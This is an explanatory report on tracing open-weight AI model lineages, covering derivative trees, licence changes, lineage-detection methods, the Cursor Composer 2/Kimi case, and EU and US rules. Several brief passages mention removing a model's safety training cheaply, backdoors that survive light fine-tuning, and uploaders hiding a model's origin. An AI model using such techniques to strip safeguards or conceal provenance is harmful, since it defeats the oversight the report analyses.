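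In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but the tree had grown to 147 models over five generations. IBM could easily find the 18 by looking up its own model. The other 128 came from models that someone else had published, so a warning to the developers of the first 18 would reach later developers only if the publishers in between passed it on.

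Most lines of descent are short. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 40,922 chains that continued to a grandparent, so only about a fifth of the fine-tuned models were more than one step from the start of their line. Developers seldom build further models from compressed versions or adapters.

A developer's licence conditions should pass from a parent model to its children, but often they don't. In about 48,000 of 320,065 links between parent and child models (15%), the child had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

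Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of being sued. They did not check how many of the licence changes broke the parent model's terms, and some uploaders may simply have picked a familiar licence from a list. Relabelling a model probably doesn't cancel the original developer's conditions, so a hospital that trusted the new label could break conditions it had never seen.

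A derivative's model card was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases showing that software had written at least part of them. A short card may be adequate, since it can refer readers to the parent's. But only the person who made the derivative can describe what they changed, and software that fills in a template can't explain why they chose their training data or what they tested.

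### Whose models people build on

A family tree counts a model nobody uses the same as one with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined use through Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Many of its figures also exclude models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is using.

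Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Among models published in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Individuals with no listed affiliation had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

The most popular account that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe accounts that compress, fine-tune or repackage well-known models as a new layer of intermediaries between base developers and users. They therefore also calculated shares that credit downloads of a derivative to the developer of its base model.

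These intermediaries make tracing harder, because a user may never visit the original developer's page. But they could also make warnings easier to spread. If the developer of a faulty base persuaded lmstudio-community to replace its copies, new users would get the correction where they already download models. No one requires an intermediary to do this, and anyone who had already downloaded the old copy would still have it.

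The same study found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Even someone who traces a derivative back to its base is now less likely to find out what data the base was trained on.

### Why declared parents are not enough

Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record details of 2,875 of the most downloaded models, including what each was derived from, because Hugging Face's own data often lacked these details. The data is probably no better for obscure models. The same gaps weakened the study of flagged models by Nguyen and colleagues.

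Some uploaders also have reasons to lie about a model's origin. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of deception. An uploader may alter another developer's model and hide where it came from, or falsely claim that a successful model descends from their own to get credit for it. According to the paper, sites such as Hugging Face often have no good way to check for either.

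Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that attribution and accountability "thin out at every step" as people download, modify and re-upload a model. They offer no measurements, but the shrinking model cards are some evidence for the claim about attribution. They propose keeping frontier models off public download sites and giving access only to identified users. This would solve the tracing problem for those models but would give up most of what supporters value in open release.

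### Working out parentage from the weights

Researchers can also look for evidence of descent in the models themselves. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out which of two related models came first by comparing both with a third model from the same family. Fine-tuning usually moves each derivative away from the base in its own direction, so the directions from the base to any two derivatives are more or less unrelated. The directions from one derivative to the base and to another derivative are similar, because both involve undoing the first derivative's fine-tuning.

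In the toy model, the base is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the hospital's change is (0.1, 0, −0.1). Suppose a second hospital's change is (0.1, 0, 0.1). The method measures the overlap between two directions as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. From the base, the overlap between the two changes is 0. From the first hospital's model, the direction to the base is (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and the direction to the second hospital's model is (0, 0, 0.2), so the overlap is about 0.71. The base has the lower overlap, so the method correctly identifies it as the parent.

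The method can get the order wrong if the derivatives had similar training. Let ρ be the overlap between the two changes as seen from the base, and λ the size of the hospital's change divided by the size of the third model's. The method names the right parent only if

ρ < λ/2

If the hospital's training moved the weights only a tenth as far as the third model's training did, an overlap above 0.05 would make the hospital's model look like the parent. A lightly fine-tuned model is therefore harder to place in the lineage than a heavily fine-tuned one, unless the investigator can find a third model that also changed very little.

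Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. They also tested an earlier method, by Nikolic and colleagues, that compares models' outputs to decide whether two models are related at all.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are these two models related? | Earlier method | Found 91.25% of true pairs; 99.32% of the matches it reported were correct |
| Which of this parent and child came first? | Witness Overlap | 95.3% correct |
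| Are these two models parent and child, or siblings? | Witness Overlap | 82.4% correct, giving both kinds equal weight |
| Which model in this family is the base? | Witness Overlap | 15 of 16 families with one version of the method, all 16 with another |

These error rates are low enough to help an investigator who already suspects a particular model, but they are less suited to a search of the whole site. The test of relatedness used 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones, and it missed 14 derivatives and produced one false match. At that rate, comparing a faulty base with all 1.86 million models would produce about 775 false matches. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single error, and many of those models would be easy to rule out because they process images or sound. Still, a developer that relied on such a search could send hundreds of warnings to the wrong people.

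The researchers also had to check the method's answers against the lineage that uploaders had declared, and they chose mostly popular models. Some of the method's apparent mistakes could be errors in those declarations. Its accuracy could also be quite different on models whose makers hid the parent, which are the ones an investigator would most want to trace.

Shang and colleagues designed their method for disputes. It subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the parent's initial weights, which gives a third model of the same size. It then checks whether this model's knowledge and the child's add up to the parent's. They assume that a trusted authority runs the check using evidence from the parent's developer and the suspect's weights, which it obtains through legal channels. A company that thinks a rival stole its model might get a court to order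 this check. But a developer that only wants to warn people about a dosage error has no such case against the hospital, and doesn't know which hospital to ask.

None of these methods can find a model if outsiders can see neither its weights nor its outputs. They are also unreliable for detecting distillation, which copies a model's behaviour but not its weights.

### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

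In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software, without mentioning that it was built on another developer's model. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer known as Fynn examined the service's replies within hours of the release and found an internal name that began "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi.

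Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog from the start". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared possible base models on coding knowledge, among other things, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor then continued pretraining the model on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

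Cursor doesn't seem to have broken Moonshot's terms. Moonshot said Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Fireworks could therefore have passed a warning about Kimi K2.5 to Cursor. But if Cursor's customers had read about a security flaw in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 came out, they would have had no reason to think it might affect them.

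Outsiders learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi because Cursor left Kimi's name in the software's replies, a name that a more careful company would have removed. Composer 2 is proprietary, so they couldn't have compared its weights with Kimi's. They might have noticed similar outputs, although Cursor's extensive training would have weakened the resemblance.

Moonshot's next licence may help it keep track of its largest users. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The licence also has a branding requirement for companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which Cursor far exceeds. Moonshot presumably wrote these terms to earn money and recognition, but they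 would also give it a list of companies to contact about a fault, although the list would not include a hospital with its own private copy.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it and places it on the European market. Providers' duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

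| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Models with a free and open-source licence | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
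| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The documentation for downstream developers has to cover the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its architecture and size, how to build it into other software, and the type and origin of its training data. It must let them understand what the model can and can't do, and the provider has to keep it up to date. If the hospital's base model came from an ordinary provider that later discovered the dosage error, the provider would arguably have to add the error to this documentation. But the Act only requires the provider to make the documentation available, not to find the hospital and warn it.

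A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to do even that. To qualify, it must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning seems to be that this already gives downstream developers much of what they need. That is unconvincing for faults, because the hospital can't get a list of known errors from the weights. The exemption therefore frees the developers least likely to know their users from the duty that comes closest to a duty to warn.

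Downloadable weights alone don't make a model free and open-source. The European Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence doesn't qualify if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or limits use once a product has a certain number of users. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, so Moonshot would owe European downstream developers full documentation.

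The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Providers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and encourages them to focus on building in safeguards beforehand, documenting the model clearly and telling downstream users about risks.

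### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold is only indicative, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

Suppose the hospital starts from a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the original took

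6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, which is a lot of consultations, it uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The hospital falls short of the threshold by a factor of 5,000. To reach it, the hospital would need 5 trillion tokens, or more than 1.6 billion consultations at 3,000 tokens each.

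If someone can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model's training took, the guidelines provide a fallback threshold. For an original without systemic risk, it is a third of the 10²³ operations at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The hospital's training would be about one-eightieth of that. As a result, people who build on a poorly documented model can become providers with much less training than people who build on a large, well-documented one.

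Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into the base, or nine times the threshold. If he is right and Cursor offers Composer 2 in Europe, the Commission would probably regard Cursor as the provider of a new model. Its duties would cover only its modification, so it would have to describe the data it added but not the data Moonshot used to train Kimi.

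The test gives a clear answer in both cases, but it measures the cost of a change rather than its effect. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, another model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200, far below a third of what Meta spent training the model. Someone who did this and published the result would not become a provider, even though the new model would answer requests that Meta had trained the original to refuse.

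Several people could also modify a model in turn, each staying below the threshold. The last version might behave nothing like the first, but none of them would legally count as its provider. A lower threshold would cover some of them, but it would also cover thousands of hobbyists and hospitals whose changes are harmless. A test based on behaviour would be fairer in principle, but somebody would have to run it on every derivative.

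A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, and a company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider.

The hospital still has responsibilities for the system it built. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are strictest for high-risk ones, including AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Software that only writes up what a doctor said may not count as a medical device, but software that suggests doses is much more likely to.

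A patient's claim for compensation would depend on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. An organisation that makes a product for its own use can also count as the manufacturer, so the hospital could be liable for a fault that came from a volunteer's model. If a company had published the model as part of its business, the patient might also have a claim against that company, provided a court accepted that weights alone are software.

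### What the US government has done about open models

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Its measures on open-weight models mostly concern where a model comes from.

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review of advanced models | Began in August 2026 | Tests models before release; apparently leaves out all open-weight models |
| Order on DeepSeek | Public since October 2026 | Bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems |
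| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress in early September 2026 | Would promote American open models and publicise the risks of foreign adversaries' models |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would make large frontier developers report critical safety incidents |
| Disclosure rule | Under discussion in November 2026 | Would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models |

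MacCarthy notes that the voluntary review seems to exclude both American open models and the capable Chinese ones that many American companies use. He thinks the review is voluntary in name only, because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. American developers of closed models may therefore face pressure to submit them for testing, while Chinese open models with similar abilities are exempt. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has examined some Chinese open models anyway, including Kimi K3, but its findings did not restrict who could use the models.

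The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the Open-Source AI Leadership Act as an attempt to increase the use of American open models while drawing attention to the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece from Chinese state media, adds that the bill would require regular public announcements about those risks, and accuses its supporters of double standards. The source is plainly hostile, but it has a point, because a dosage error in the hospital's base model would put patients at the same risk whether the developer is in Beijing or Boston. Announcements about foreign models could still help the hospital if they named specific faults and versions.

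The Great American AI Act would go further in some respects. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI over three years. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models, but states could still regulate models after deployment. A state could set rules for the hospital's note-taker, but it could do little about how a frontier developer had trained the base model, even if that training caused the fault.

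On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that the models had become widespread in the American economy but that the extent of their use was hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

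A ban like this depends on tracing derivatives. The chairmen's recommendation refers to "PRC-developed AI models", which leaves open whether Composer 2 is one. Its base is Chinese, but an American company did about three-quarters of the training. If the ban covers any model derived from a Chinese one, the government would have to trace the lineage of every model its contractors use. If it covers only models whose last developer is Chinese, an American company could make a Chinese model acceptable by fine-tuning it lightly, which would not remove a backdoor in the base.

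The proposed disclosure rule would run into the same difficulty, because a company can disclose only what it knows. The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Treasury and the White House's science office have discussed the rule as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions. If Airbnb rented a model whose provider had kept quiet about the base model, as Cursor did at first, Airbnb could honestly report that it used no Chinese models. A rule that made every developer name its base model, whatever the model's country of origin, would be more useful for safety and harder to get around.

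Cursor has told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would be expensive because Cursor's own training is tied to Kimi's weights, and it would probably have to repeat most of that training on a new base.

### Harms that nobody clearly has to prevent

An injured person can usually find somebody to sue or report. A hospital, for example, owes its patients reasonable care whichever model it uses. But often nobody has a legal duty to stop the same fault from harming other people.

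| Harm | Who may have to answer for it | What nobody clearly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A note-taker repeats a dosage error from an exempt open base model | The hospital, to its patient | Tell other hospitals with the same base |
| Harmless fine-tuning by a volunteer weakens a model's refusals, and a stranger uses it to commit a crime | The stranger | Test the derivative before publishing it |
| A model that an anonymous user merged from several others reveals a woman's medical records | Whoever runs the model | Find out which parent contained the records, and tell its other users |
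| Many employers' systems, all built on one base, slightly disfavour the same group | Each employer, for its own decisions | Measure or correct the combined effect |

In the first case, the hospital could report the fault to the base model's developer, who could publish a correction. Both would be acting voluntarily. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties probably wouldn't apply, because they cover only security flaws.

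The volunteer in the second case may not have done anything wrong by ordinary standards. They might, for example, have fine-tuned a model on recipes, with no reason to expect this to make it more likely to explain how to make a poison. The developer tested the base model before release, and it refused such requests. The criminal is clearly to blame, but punishing him doesn't remove the derivative, which stays on the site until somebody tests it.

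The merged model is the hardest to trace because the methods that Laufer and colleagues and Li and colleagues used to trace descent assume that each model has one parent. If the uploader listed no parents, an investigator might have to test every plausible one for the woman's records. European data protection law gives her rights against an organisation that holds her data, but she first has to find out which organisations hold it. An organisation that runs a copy on a private server is as hard to find as the hospital.

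Discrimination law deals with employers one at a time. Suppose a shared base model makes each of 50 employers 2% less likely to interview women. A difference this small would be very hard to detect in any one employer's records, and each employer might have a reasonable defence. The base model's developer could measure the bias once for all of them, but it doesn't make hiring decisions and may not know that employers use its model.
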